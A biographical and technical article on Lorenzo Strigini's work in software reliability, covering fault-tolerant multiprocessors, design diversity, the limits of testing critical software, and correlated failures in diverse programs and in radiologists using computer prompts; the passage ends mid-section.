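# Lorenzo Strigini: Career and Research in Software Reliability

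## Career, posts and collaborators

Lorenzo Strigini is an Italian engineer who studies how far people can rely on computer systems, especially software, when a failure could be fatal. He is Professor of Systems Engineering at City St George's, University of London. He joined its Centre for Software Reliability in 1995 and directed it from 2012 to 2024. Most of his work there is probabilistic, and concerns what engineers can and cannot conclude about how likely a program is to fail from evidence such as test results. Earlier, in Pisa, he helped design computers that keep working when parts fail, and for a few years he also worked on high-speed networks.

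### Basic terms

Dependability, the field's general term, is the extent to which users are justified in relying on a system. It covers reliability, safety, availability and security. A fault is a defect in the system. Hardware faults can be physical, like a burnt-out chip, but software does not wear out. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces software faults to human mistakes and oversights in specifying, designing, building or maintaining a program. A failure is the wrong behaviour that a fault causes on some input. The input that triggers a fault may not occur for years, so a program can contain many faults and still have a good reliability record. Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep delivering its service while faults are causing errors inside it.

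Engineers measure reliability in two main ways. For systems that act only when needed, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd). For systems that operate continuously, it is the failure rate, which is the number of failures per hour of operation or, for a car, per mile.

Strigini's calculations mostly use Bayesian statistics, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something. Suppose an engineer thinks a program has a 50% chance of never failing and a 50% chance of failing on average once in a thousand demands. The program then handles a thousand demands without failing. That was certain to happen if the program never fails, and had about a 37% chance if it fails at the other rate. The engineer's belief that it never fails should therefore rise from 50% before the evidence (the prior)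 to about 73% after it (the posterior).

### Pisa and MuTEAM

Strigini completed a five-year degree in electronic engineering at the University of Pisa in 1980. He then held a research fellowship at Selenia, an Italian electronics company, until 1983. From 1984 to 1995 he was a researcher at the Istituto di Elaborazione dell'Informazione (IEI), the information processing institute of Italy's National Research Council (CNR) in Pisa.

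His first papers date from the Selenia years and concern MuTEAM, an experimental computer made up of many microprocessors. The processors were grouped in clusters, and the programs on them cooperated by sending each other messages. Cardini, Corsini and colleagues (1981) explain in *MUTEAM* that the computer was meant for embedded real-time use, where it would sit inside a larger machine and have to respond on time. CNR's national computer science programme supported the project.

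MuTEAM was unusual in having no central control. *MUTEAM* (Corsini, Simoncini and Strigini, 1984) describes a three-phase response to faults, in which parallel processes carried out each phase without a supervisor. In the first phase, diagnosis, every computer in the system ran a process whose only job was to look for faults. The system then reconfigured itself around the faulty part, and finally recovered by returning to an earlier saved state and continuing from there. *A proposal for fault-tolerance in a multiprocessor system* (Corsini, Lopriore and Strigini, 1982) constrained the design by assuming a machine with no disks or other mass storage and requiring that it never send a wrong output to the outside world, even with a fault present.

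Ciompi and Grandoni (1981), in *Self-diagnosis in multimicroprocessor systems*, point out that diagnosis without a supervisor still works, if less powerfully, after the system has lost some of its parts, and that it can run without interrupting normal work. They also wanted regular checks to catch hidden faults before several of them combined into a catastrophic failure. The drawback was that applications were more complex to write, since recovery depended on extra code inside each program. Briatico, Ciuffoletti and colleagues, in *Error Detection/Fault Treatment in the MuTEAM System*, proposed a precompiler that would insert this code automatically.

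### Los Angeles and DEDIX

Spare processors help when a processor breaks but not when a program has a bug, because every copy of the program has the same bug. Strigini confronted this problem as a visiting scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from 1985 to 1987. Algirdas Avizienis had been working there since 1975 on "N-version programming", in which separate teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a vote.

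Strigini was one of the designers of DEDIX (for "design diversity experiments"), the UCLA testbed for design diversity. Avizienis, Gunningberg, Kelly and colleagues describe it in *Software Fault-Tolerance by Design Diversity DEDIX* (1985). DEDIX ran the versions of a program at the same time, on one machine or on several connected by a local network. Each version stopped at preset points and handed over its results so far. A decision algorithm looked for a majority answer, and any version in the minority received the corrected values before continuing.

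Voting on the results of real programs is difficult because two correct versions can differ in the last decimal place if they calculate in a different order, and a strict comparison would reject one of them. For such numbers, DEDIX took the median of all the answers and rejected a version only if its answer was too far from the median. It made a similar allowance for text, since a misspelt word in a message to a human operator was only a "cosmetic" error and it made little sense to reject a version for that.

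Avizienis recalls that UCLA developed DEDIX alongside two programming exercises. In one, programmers wrote six versions of an automatic landing program for an airliner, each in a different programming language. The other produced five versions for a joint study by NASA and four universities. *A Second Generation Experiment in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Knight, 1986) describes how the plans for that study shrank. The researchers originally wanted to find out whether a fault-tolerant program is more reliable than an ordinary one for the same money, since almost any program can become as reliable as one likes with an unlimited budget. But a fair test needed far more versions than they could pay for, so they settled for testing whether the versions' faults were independent and how reliable the versions might be in combination.

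DEDIX was a working tool for a method whose benefit nobody had yet measured. Earlier experiments had shown that the method was feasible but, in Knight's view, had not conclusively shown that it made software more reliable. The UCLA group had deliberately played down numerical predictions because the results of any one exercise depended so much on the programmers who took part. Avizienis, Gunningberg and colleagues expected versions from independent teams to produce different and uncorrelated errors. Strigini later spent decades studying the mathematics of when that expectation fails.

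The main alternative to voting was the recovery block, in which the computer runs one version, applies an acceptance test, and goes back and tries another version only if the result fails. Strigini and Avizienis (1985) argued in *Software fault-tolerance and design diversity* that complex systems needed a more general method than either, with the supporting mechanisms in the low-level system software, where any application could use them.

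### Delta-4 and the networks

Strigini had a chance to apply this in Delta-4, a project in the European Community's ESPRIT research programme to design an architecture for dependable distributed computing. Its members first assumed that only physical faults mattered, but after some years they accepted that software faults were becoming a major cause of disruption. In *Software-fault tolerance*, Ciompi, Grandoni and Strigini (1991) worked out what protection the architecture could offer against them. They explained, for example, why it helps to have checks in the application. If a bug in the operating system delivers messages in the wrong order, the application can often notice because it knows roughly what the next message should contain. Nobody had implemented any of the design when the chapter came out.

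Strigini did his network research in the same years. In 1986 he was also a visiting researcher at Bell Communications Research in Morristown, New Jersey, the research company shared by the American regional telephone companies. In 1987 and 1988 he published three papers with A. Albanese and L. Fratta, two on routing messages between high-speed networks and one on multicast (sending a message to many receivers at once). Back in Pisa he worked with Marco Conti, Enrico Gregori, Luciano Lenzini and others on metropolitan area networks, which cover a city. Much of this work was about sharing capacity fairly among the stations that want to send. With Andrea Bondavalli he designed a protocol for a double ring in which the receiving station removes each message, freeing the rest of the ring for other traffic. His last paper on networks came out in 1992.

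### London

By then he was writing with Bev Littlewood of the Centre for Software Reliability in London. Their article "The Risks of Software" appeared in *Scientific American* in November 1992. Their best-known paper followed in 1993 and dealt with the limits of what anyone can show about critical software before it goes into use. Strigini moved to the Centre in 1995 as a Reader, a rank just below professor, and became a professor in 1999.

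Strigini's university has changed its name several times. City University, later City University London, became City, University of London when it joined the federal University of London in 2016. In 2024 it merged with St George's, a medical school in south London, and took its present name. Papers from the Centre have appeared under each of these names. Strigini stepped down as director in 2024 but remains a professor. In 2026 he published a workshop paper on the errors people make when they follow AI advice.

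He rarely publishes alone. These are his main co-authors, with the years of their joint papers:

| Co-author | Joint papers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Luca Simoncini | 1983–1992 | MuTEAM, Delta-4, languages for real-time control systems |
| Andrea Bondavalli | 1990–2022 | Networks, fault-tolerant software, safety monitors for machine learning |
| Felicita Di Giandomenico | 1990–2000 | How to choose among the outputs of redundant programs; recovery from errors |
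| Antonia Bertolino | 1995–1998 | What a program's "testability" adds to its test results |
| Bev Littlewood | 1992–2022 | Limits of assessment, design diversity, replacing an old system with a new one |
| Peter Popov | 1998–2025 | Reliability of diverse software, database servers, road hazards |
| Andrey Povyakalo | from 2003 | Computer aids in breast screening, confidence in fault-free software |
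| Peter Bishop | from 2014 | Worst-case estimates, learning from past safe operation, doubt in safety arguments |
| Kizito Salako | 2013–2024 | Diversity in development, autonomous vehicles, changed systems |
| Xingyu Zhao | 2017–2025 | Conservative Bayesian methods, autonomous vehicles |

Eugenio Alberdi and Peter Ayton also regularly co-wrote the breast-screening studies. Several of the London collaborators were long-term colleagues. City, University of London's *Staff* page from Strigini's time as director lists Littlewood (by then emeritus), Popov, Povyakalo, Bishop and Salako at the Centre.

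Zhao is the one who left the Centre. He took his doctorate there, and his supervisors were Littlewood and Robin Bloomfield, according to Wuhan University's *Xingyu Zhao*, so Strigini was his co-author, not his supervisor. Zhao then joined a research group at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh before becoming a lecturer at Liverpool, according to the University of Liverpool's *Dr Xingyu Zhao*. He later worked at Warwick and has been a full professor at Wuhan since 2026. He wrote the papers on road testing of autonomous vehicles with Strigini, Salako and two Heriot-Watt colleagues during his time in Edinburgh.

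### Projects

Nuclear work is the longest-running part of Strigini's funded research. DISPO, the Diverse Software Project, studied diverse software for the Control and Instrumentation Nuclear Industry Forum. In the late 1990s, as part of the ESPRIT project DeVa, Strigini, Littlewood and others examined the use of Bayesian belief networks (diagrams that link pieces of evidence by probabilities) to judge the safety of nuclear computer systems. In 1997 Strigini and Littlewood also wrote guidelines on statistical testing for a European Space Agency project. The guidelines are available in City Research Online, the university's open archive.

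A second group of projects dealt with people. DIRC included the case study of computer aids for cancer detection, and Cancer Research UK funded a follow-up on the unexpected effects of such aids. INDEED continued the interdisciplinary approach to design and evaluation. UnCoDe studied how uncertainty and confidence in a safety argument affect the decisions of the experts who approve critical systems. Strigini's interest in this area predates these projects, and in 1994 he wrote a technical report on what psychology can teach engineers about the limits of their own judgement.

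SESAMO and AQUAS dealt with how safety and security interact. A measure that improves one can harm the other, and specialists in the two fields come from different professional cultures, which Strigini considers a separate problem. The most recent funding of known amount came from Intel. In October 2019 Strigini, Bloomfield, Popov and Artur Garcez joined the company's research institute on safe automated vehicles, together with teams from four other European universities. Intel contributed US$278,000 to the London team for work on how to justify the safety of such vehicles, according to the Centre for Software Reliability's *News*.

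### Honours and professional roles

Since 1980, Strigini has been a member of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems, a group concerned with safety and security in industry. He has also belonged to the IEEE Computer Society since 1982 and to Working Group 10.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing since 1990. The working group covers dependable computing and fault tolerance, and Avizienis credits it with a leading part in promoting the field.

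He gave keynote talks at two workshops of the International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering. The first, in Naples in 2014, was about certification and what else people need to have confidence in software. The second, in Berlin in 2019, was about how different models and professional cultures make it harder to keep a complex system safe, secure and reliable at once. At the 2019 symposium, the road-testing paper with Zhao was one of three candidates for the best paper award, out of 134 papers. In 2016, a paper with Ilir Gashi and Povyakalo on diversity, safety and security reached the best-paper session of the European Dependable Computing Conference.

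His most notable prize, the 2005 Herbert M. Stauffer Award for best clinical paper, came from the Association of University Radiologists. It went to a 2004 article by Alberdi, Povyakalo, Strigini and Ayton on how wrong computer prompts affect people who read mammograms. City, University of London's *Lorenzo Strigini*, a publication list he maintained himself, records the award.

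## How much can be shown about critical software before it is used

Critical equipment on civil airliners must suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour), or about 114,000 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that nobody could know, with the methods of the time, that complex software was this reliable before it went into service.

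The requirement is understandable. If 1,000 aircraft each fly nine hours a day for 30 years, they fly roughly 100 million hours in total, and a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a 0.1 chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, so the total risk is higher. Some requirements were even stricter, such as less than one failure in 10¹² hours for a processor used in urban trains. Littlewood and Strigini called such levels "ultra-high".

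The American guidance behind the 10⁻⁹ figure excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought this unreasonable. If the figure comes from an analysis of how much risk passengers can accept, it has to cover every cause of a crash, including programmers' mistakes.

### What testing can show

The best result a test can give is no failures at all. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, under conditions like those of real use. Littlewood and Strigini assume that failures arrive at random at some constant rate λ. An engineer who knew λ would put the chance of surviving another t hours at e^(−λt). Without knowing it, she has to average over all the possible rates, giving more weight to the low ones because they make a clean test more likely. If she starts with no idea and treats every rate as equally plausible, the weight on each rate after the test is t₀e^(−λt₀), and the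 average comes to:

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance (1,000/2,000) of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 10,000 hours is 9%, and another million, about one in a thousand. The median time to the next failure equals the time already run, so an engineer who wants a median of 10⁹ hours needs 10⁹ hours without a failure.

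Few engineers start with no idea how reliable a program is, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic. They also considered an engineer with definite beliefs, who wants a median time to failure of only a million hours and can test for only 1,000. Under two priors that would give her this result, she is nearly as confident before the test as after it. One gives the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test, and the other gives it 49.9%. A test without failures raises either figure to 50%.

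In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar result using classical statistics, which does not use priors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), they considered a requirement that the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight be no more than 10⁻⁹. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

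Butler and Finelli's arithmetic also shows that testing can be practical for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a month in real use and a tester can feed it one every tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days. They set this case aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. Reactor protection systems, which may wait a year between demands, are closer to the once-a-month case.

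Most tests do find failures, and programmers then fix the faults. Littlewood and Strigini looked at whether this gets to high reliability any faster, using failure data from a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 |

Test time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and the only way to rule that out is another long run without failure. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from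 the debugging record of one small program and estimated that it would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation target, and that the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

### Why other evidence does not close the gap

Engineers in other fields often trust a new design before it has a long record of use. They can make a structure stronger than it needs to be, and if it survives twice the normal load, it will survive the normal one. This reasoning does not work for software, because software fails on particular combinations of inputs, not when a measurable stress gets too high.

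A developer's good record is some evidence that its next product will be good. Suppose a company has used the same method on n products and all of them met the requirement. For someone who started with no view of the method, the chance that the next product will also meet it is (n+1)/(n+2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%, and reaching 99.9% would take 998 successes.

Littlewood and Strigini consider even this generous. The rule assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a way to measure similarity between software products. It is unclear, for example, whether an automatic landing system is similar to a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Developers also seldom know whether their earlier products reached ultra-high reliability.

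Mathematical proof that a program matches its specification has two weaknesses. The proof may contain a mistake, although Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to make this much rarer. More fundamentally, a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong about the real world. They thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such case.

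Combining a good development record with testing justifies more confidence than either alone, but less than one might hope. In Bayesian terms, the belief justified by the record becomes the prior for the test. The record supports only a modest prior, and a feasible test adds little to it. Building separate versions of the program does not solve this problem either, because they tend to fail on the same inputs.

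Ultra-reliable software may still be possible. American telephone switches reportedly kept within their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but people learned this from years of use.

Littlewood and Strigini saw two ways to respond to the problem. One is to design the surrounding system so that it depends less on software. British nuclear guidance encouraged this by not accepting claims of a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, which pushed designers towards separate backup systems. The other way is to approve the software on different grounds, as civil aviation does.

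### Whether design faults have probabilities at all

Some engineers reject the question. They argue that a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, so a program is either right or wrong and has no reliability to measure. Nick Tudor, of the British verification company D-RisQ, has persistently defended this view. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, Tudor (2020) calls it "a nonsense" to treat software as failing the way hardware does, and says he would rather have a reason to trust the software. In his contribution to *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), he complains that bad advice forces engineers to take expensive precautions without a sound justification.

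Littlewood had been answering this objection for thirty years. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), he agrees that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when they recur, but points out that the inputs are uncertain, so nobody knows when that will happen. This seems right, even for those who doubt that very high reliability can be demonstrated. Butler and Finelli, who thought it could not be, modelled software failures as random for the same reason.

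Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, made a more specific attack on the Bernoulli process, a standard model in which every run of a program has the same chance of failure, regardless of earlier runs. A program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run will work 65,535 times and then fail. A program that cannot handle 29 February can start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without trouble and fail the next day.

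Littlewood and Strigini (2022) replied in the next issue of the same journal with *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. They called the leap-day case a textbook mistake, because a proper test of a program that depends on the date has to sample the dates on which people will use it. In their 1997 guidelines for the European Space Agency, they had explained how to test programs that carry information over from one run to the next. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, similarly argued that the model applies to the counter only if the tester resets the memory before each run, so that the runs do not affect each other.

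The two sides disagree less than they seem to about where the model applies. Daniels and Tudor accept that it might suit a simple safety interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs. Littlewood and Strigini accept that it does not suit everything, and defend its use for reactor protection systems, where demands are rare and one is unlikely to affect the next. Daniels and Tudor do have a point that, in practice, it is hard to list everything in a program's surroundings that might matter, and a tester who misses something will be too confident.

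### Whether good practice can justify a number

The aviation industry's software guidance, DO-178B (1992) and its successor DO-178C, sets objectives for developing and checking a program, with more objectives for more dangerous functions. The drafters set no numerical target for software errors because, they explained, the available methods could not produce trustworthy results at the required level. Littlewood and Strigini summarized in 1993 that, since nobody could prove the required failure rate, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some readers called this summary a caricature.

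Supporters of DO-178B argued that since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, the committee was right not to ask for it. Daniels and Tudor also cite the service record. When they wrote, about 27,000 commercial jets were in service, and in nearly 30 years no aircraft had been lost on a passenger flight because DO-178B software failed to meet its requirements. They conclude that meeting the standard's objectives has been sufficient, and that engineers can have evidence of safety before a system enters service.

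They also argue that methods have improved. In a 2018 trial on automotive software with 48 planted errors, human reviewers and two automated tools each found all of them. The formal-methods tool, which Tudor's company makes, was 60–80% faster and also found an error that nobody had planted. The trial is good evidence that formal methods save time, but it gives little information about how often the finished software would fail.

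Littlewood and Strigini agree that the flying record is extraordinarily impressive, but they object that "30 years without such an accident" is itself a statistical argument, and is incomplete. Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of these systems achieved 10⁻⁹, and that following DO-178B was the reason, before they could estimate the chance that the next aircraft type will achieve it too. If twenty types had succeeded, that chance would be 21/22, or about 95%, under the rule for development records.

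The record may not reach 10⁻⁹ anyway. Littlewood estimated in 2015 that critical computers on aircraft like the Airbus A320 had demonstrated a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, after hundreds of millions of hours in service. Daniels and Tudor also leave out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. They count the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes among these and conclude that requirements are the weakest part. Leaving out such accidents is fair when judging the programming, but the 10⁻⁹ limit also applies to catastrophes caused by unsafe requirements.

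The main question is whether good practice can justify a numerical claim. Daniels and Tudor think good practice gives enough assurance without one. Littlewood and Strigini think it can support a number, but only if someone measures how well it works.

### Fault-freeness

*Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two camps. The "statistical" camp wants to infer failure rates from realistic testing or use, while the "perfectionist" camp wants convincing signs that the program has no faults. Reviews, proofs and careful design are meant to prevent or remove faults, so they are evidence that a program may have none, but only indirect evidence of how often it fails.

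Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, turned this into a theory of certification. Let p be the probability that the program has no dangerous fault, and let q be the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. Then:

chance of surviving n flights = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights grows, but the first stays the same. Suppose p is 0.99 and q is one in 100,000. The chance of failure on the first flight is 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷, and the chance of surviving 100 million flights is still 99%. A program that certainly has a fault and fails on one flight in ten million has the same chance of failing on the first flight, but its chance of surviving 100 million flights is about 1 in 22,000.

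That leaves the 1% chance that the program has a fault. Rushby and colleagues handle this with conservative Bayesian inference, which here means assuming the worst possible value of q. They found that their prediction stays well above p as long as the flights already completed are at least a tenth of the total in question. Test flights before certification might number 1,000, while a successful aircraft type may make 100 million or more. But a regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then supply evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

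They offer this as the first scientific explanation of how certification works in industries like aviation. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels they list, and on this account the extra work makes it more likely that the program has no faults. The explanation also partly supports the defenders of DO-178B. It lacks a measured value of p. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met a group of objectives and say how many would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address. That would be a start, but it would measure the certifiers' opinions.

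### What the authors would change

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier conclusion but said they would now put more weight on confidence. Engineers can't be certain that a system's probability of failure on demand is below a given figure, so they should state both the figure and their confidence in it. Littlewood and Strigini would also treat evidence of good practice as evidence that software is free of faults. They were disappointed that so few people had collected such evidence. For example, nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

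They denied having said that no one can claim a probability of failure on demand better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, a view other authors had credited to them. They called the idea of one limit for all systems absurd. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Faster computers had already moved it by letting engineers run far more simulated tests. With more tests, though, other doubts matter more, such as whether the program that checks the results is correct.

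People still disagree about what Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper showed. Ladkin (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, takes it to mean that statistics cannot establish, before a system is used, that it meets any of the top three of the four safety levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems. Jones (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, reads the paper as showing only that doing so takes a great deal of work and may cost too much. For systems that act on demand, Jones is closer to what Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011. At 99% confidence, demonstrating a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, whereas demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 4.6 billion hours without one. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2022 that statistical testing eventually demonstrated 10⁻³ with high confidence for the computerised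 protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that standards are unlikely to require reliability measurement, since it is possible for only some software, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that Sizewell B's protection had needed a pfd of 10⁻⁷ from two systems working together, while the planned UK EPR, a French reactor design, needed 10⁻⁹, also from two systems. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, Sizewell B paired a computerised system, with a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁴ on its own, with a hardware-based one. (In 2022 Littlewood and Strigini gave the requirement for the computerised system as 10⁻³.)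 The EPR's designers relied on two computerised systems, claiming 10⁻⁵ for one and 10⁻⁴ for the other. The British regulator judged that these claims would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". By the time of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the designers had lowered their claims for the computerised systems and added a safety system that used no computers.

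## Whether diverse software, and people with computer aids, fail together

The claims for the EPR's two computerised systems, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, multiply to 10⁻⁹, the figure the reactor needed. Multiplying them is right only if the systems fail independently, meaning that a failure of one makes the other neither more nor less likely to fail on the same demand. Strigini has spent much of his career working out how often two fallible components that back each other up fail on the same case. He began with pairs of programs and later applied the same reasoning to people who read X-rays with a computer's help.

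### Why separately written programs fail together

A reactor protection system may have two programs, either of which can shut down the reactor. Such a system fails only if both programs fail on the same demand. Even if separate teams wrote the programs without talking to each other, the programs may not fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why this does not follow. Some demands are harder to program for than others. They defined the difficulty of a demand, θ, as the chance that a program picked at random from all those that teams might write would fail on it. If two teams really do work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on a particular demand is θ × θ. But nobody knows which demand will come next, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² across all demands, with the common ones counting for more. That comes to:

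chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one demand to another. Suppose each program has a 1% chance of failing on each of the hardest tenth of demands and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one demand in a thousand. If they failed independently, both would fail on one demand in a million (10⁻⁶), but they actually fail together on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵, which is ten times as often. This is because the first program fails only on hard demands, where the second fails 1% of the time instead of 0.1%. The two would fail independently only if every demand were equally hard.

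In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether program versions fail independently, using 27 versions of one program and a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Many people, particularly in the United States, have cited this as a reason not to use design diversity. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity*, a survey of the field, that this leaves out another result. Knight and Leveson also calculated the reliability of versions voting in groups of three. The groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups were considerably worse than some single versions.

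Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that have to work in different ways, for example in different programming languages. Each way of working, A or B, has its own pattern of difficulty, and a covariance replaces the variance:

chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both teams, and negative if what is hard for one tends to be easy for the other. If the hard tenth for team A did not overlap with the hard tenth for team B, their programs would never fail together, which is better than independence. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues called the case contrived and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. They think the hard demands will nearly always overlap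 less when teams use different methods than when they use the same one, so imposing differences on the teams is worthwhile. But a very different method that produces much worse programs can also make the pair less reliable.

Both models describe averages over all the programs that teams might have written, but a regulator has to judge the two they did write. Popov and Strigini (1998) addressed this problem in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*. The 2001 survey suggests sorting demands into classes, testing each version on each class, multiplying the two failure rates within each class, and adding up the results, weighted by how common each class is. In the example above, testers who could pick out the hard tenth would get 10⁻⁵ this way instead of 10⁻⁶. Difficulty usually varies within a class as well, so the true rate at which both versions fail together is probably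 higher than this result, and a regulator should accept no lower figure.

Littlewood and colleagues also argue that the average can understate the benefit of diversity. In their example, a second version only halves the average probability of failure on demand, from 10⁻³ to 0.5 × 10⁻³, but lowers the upper bound that engineers can claim with 99% confidence from 10⁻² to 10⁻³. This could happen if the good versions all share the same few faults while the bad ones have extra faults that affect different demands. A second version would then help mainly when the first is bad.

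### Two versions or one good one

A developer could instead spend the money for a second version on improving the first. In an experiment Anderson and colleagues reported in 1985, with professional programmers working to commercial standards, a second version masked about 70% of the failures that the first would have had alone. Debugging brings diminishing returns, so getting the same improvement from one version might cost more than writing two, even if a 70% reduction looks modest for double the cost.

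Software projects vary a great deal in quality, so a second, diverse version also protects the buyer if the first turns out unusually bad. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, similarly describes diversity as protection against uncertainty, and says engineers use more of it when they know less or have more to lose.

Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. This objection is serious, since two versions written to the same wrong requirement will both be wrong. Airbus did use diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, although their certification did not depend on it. Each company used more than one type of processor.

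As of 2001, nobody had reported a catastrophic failure due to software design faults in the diverse systems then in use. This does not show that diversity helped, because a single carefully written version might have done as well. Voting between versions also makes a system more complex, which adds ways for it to fail. Littlewood and Miller constructed cases in which three diverse versions with majority voting would be less reliable than three copies of one program.

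Littlewood and colleagues were confident that two different versions are better than two copies of either one, at least in simple systems where either version can act alone. They left open whether two ordinary versions are better than one good version built for the same money. They thought the case for two versions was least doubtful when developers had already done everything useful to improve each version, or were combining existing products.

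### Four database servers

Using existing products removes most of the cost, since some are free. In *Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-The-Shelf Products*, Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2007) examined what a buyer would gain. They studied database servers, the programs that store and look up data for other programs, because many companies sell servers that accept roughly the same commands, in a language called SQL.

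Strigini and his colleagues collected 181 reports of known bugs in Oracle, Microsoft SQL Server, PostgreSQL and Interbase. Each report included the commands that triggered the bug, and they ran those commands on the other products wherever possible. Seventy bugs involved features that only one product had. Of the 111 bugs whose commands could run on at least two products, only 12 made two products fail, and none made three fail. In four of the 12, both products gave the same wrong answer without an error message, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the problem.

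A second round used 92 reports for later releases of PostgreSQL and for Firebird, the open-source descendant of Interbase. It found five more joint failures, and again none affected more than two products. Comparing the products' answers would have exposed all five, though one would have gone undetected on some inputs.

One of the five shows how separate teams can make the same mistake. A database can have a rule that no two rows may hold the same value. If three rows hold 0, 1 and 2, and a user adds 2 to each, the result is 2, 3 and 4, which the rule allows. PostgreSQL and Firebird rejected the update because they checked the rule after changing each row. Once the first row became 2, it matched the third, which had not yet changed. Oracle and Microsoft's server handled the update correctly.

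Standard backup arrangements for databases assume that a server that fails will stop or report an error. In the first round, between 44% and 66% of the bugs that caused failures, depending on the product, made the server fail without doing either. A second copy of the same server would not usually help with these bugs. Running two releases of one product would help somewhat, but pairs of different products did far better. Of 93 bugs that affected at least one of two PostgreSQL releases, 35 affected both.

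The results are encouraging, but the study counted bugs, not the failures they cause. One of the shared bugs might cause more trouble than all the others put together, and a company that uses its database in an unusual way could see very different results. On the other hand, users are more likely to report a crash than a subtly wrong answer, so the study may underestimate how much diversity would help. Gashi and colleagues recommend a diverse pair as a fairly cheap precaution for users who worry about reliability, use mostly standard features and can accept slower updates. As with DEDIX, the comparison of outputs has to ignore cosmetic differences.

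### Radiologists and computer prompts

Computer-aided detection (CAD) gives someone who reads mammograms a similar kind of backup. The software analyses the X-ray and places marks, called prompts, on areas that might be abnormal. The reader is supposed to look at the films as usual first, then check the prompts, and then decide whether to recall the patient for more tests.

A reader using CAD can see the tool's output, whereas two programs on separate computers have no access to each other's. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two versions fail together only because some cases are hard for both. With CAD, the tool and the reader may also fail together because the tool's mistake causes the reader's.

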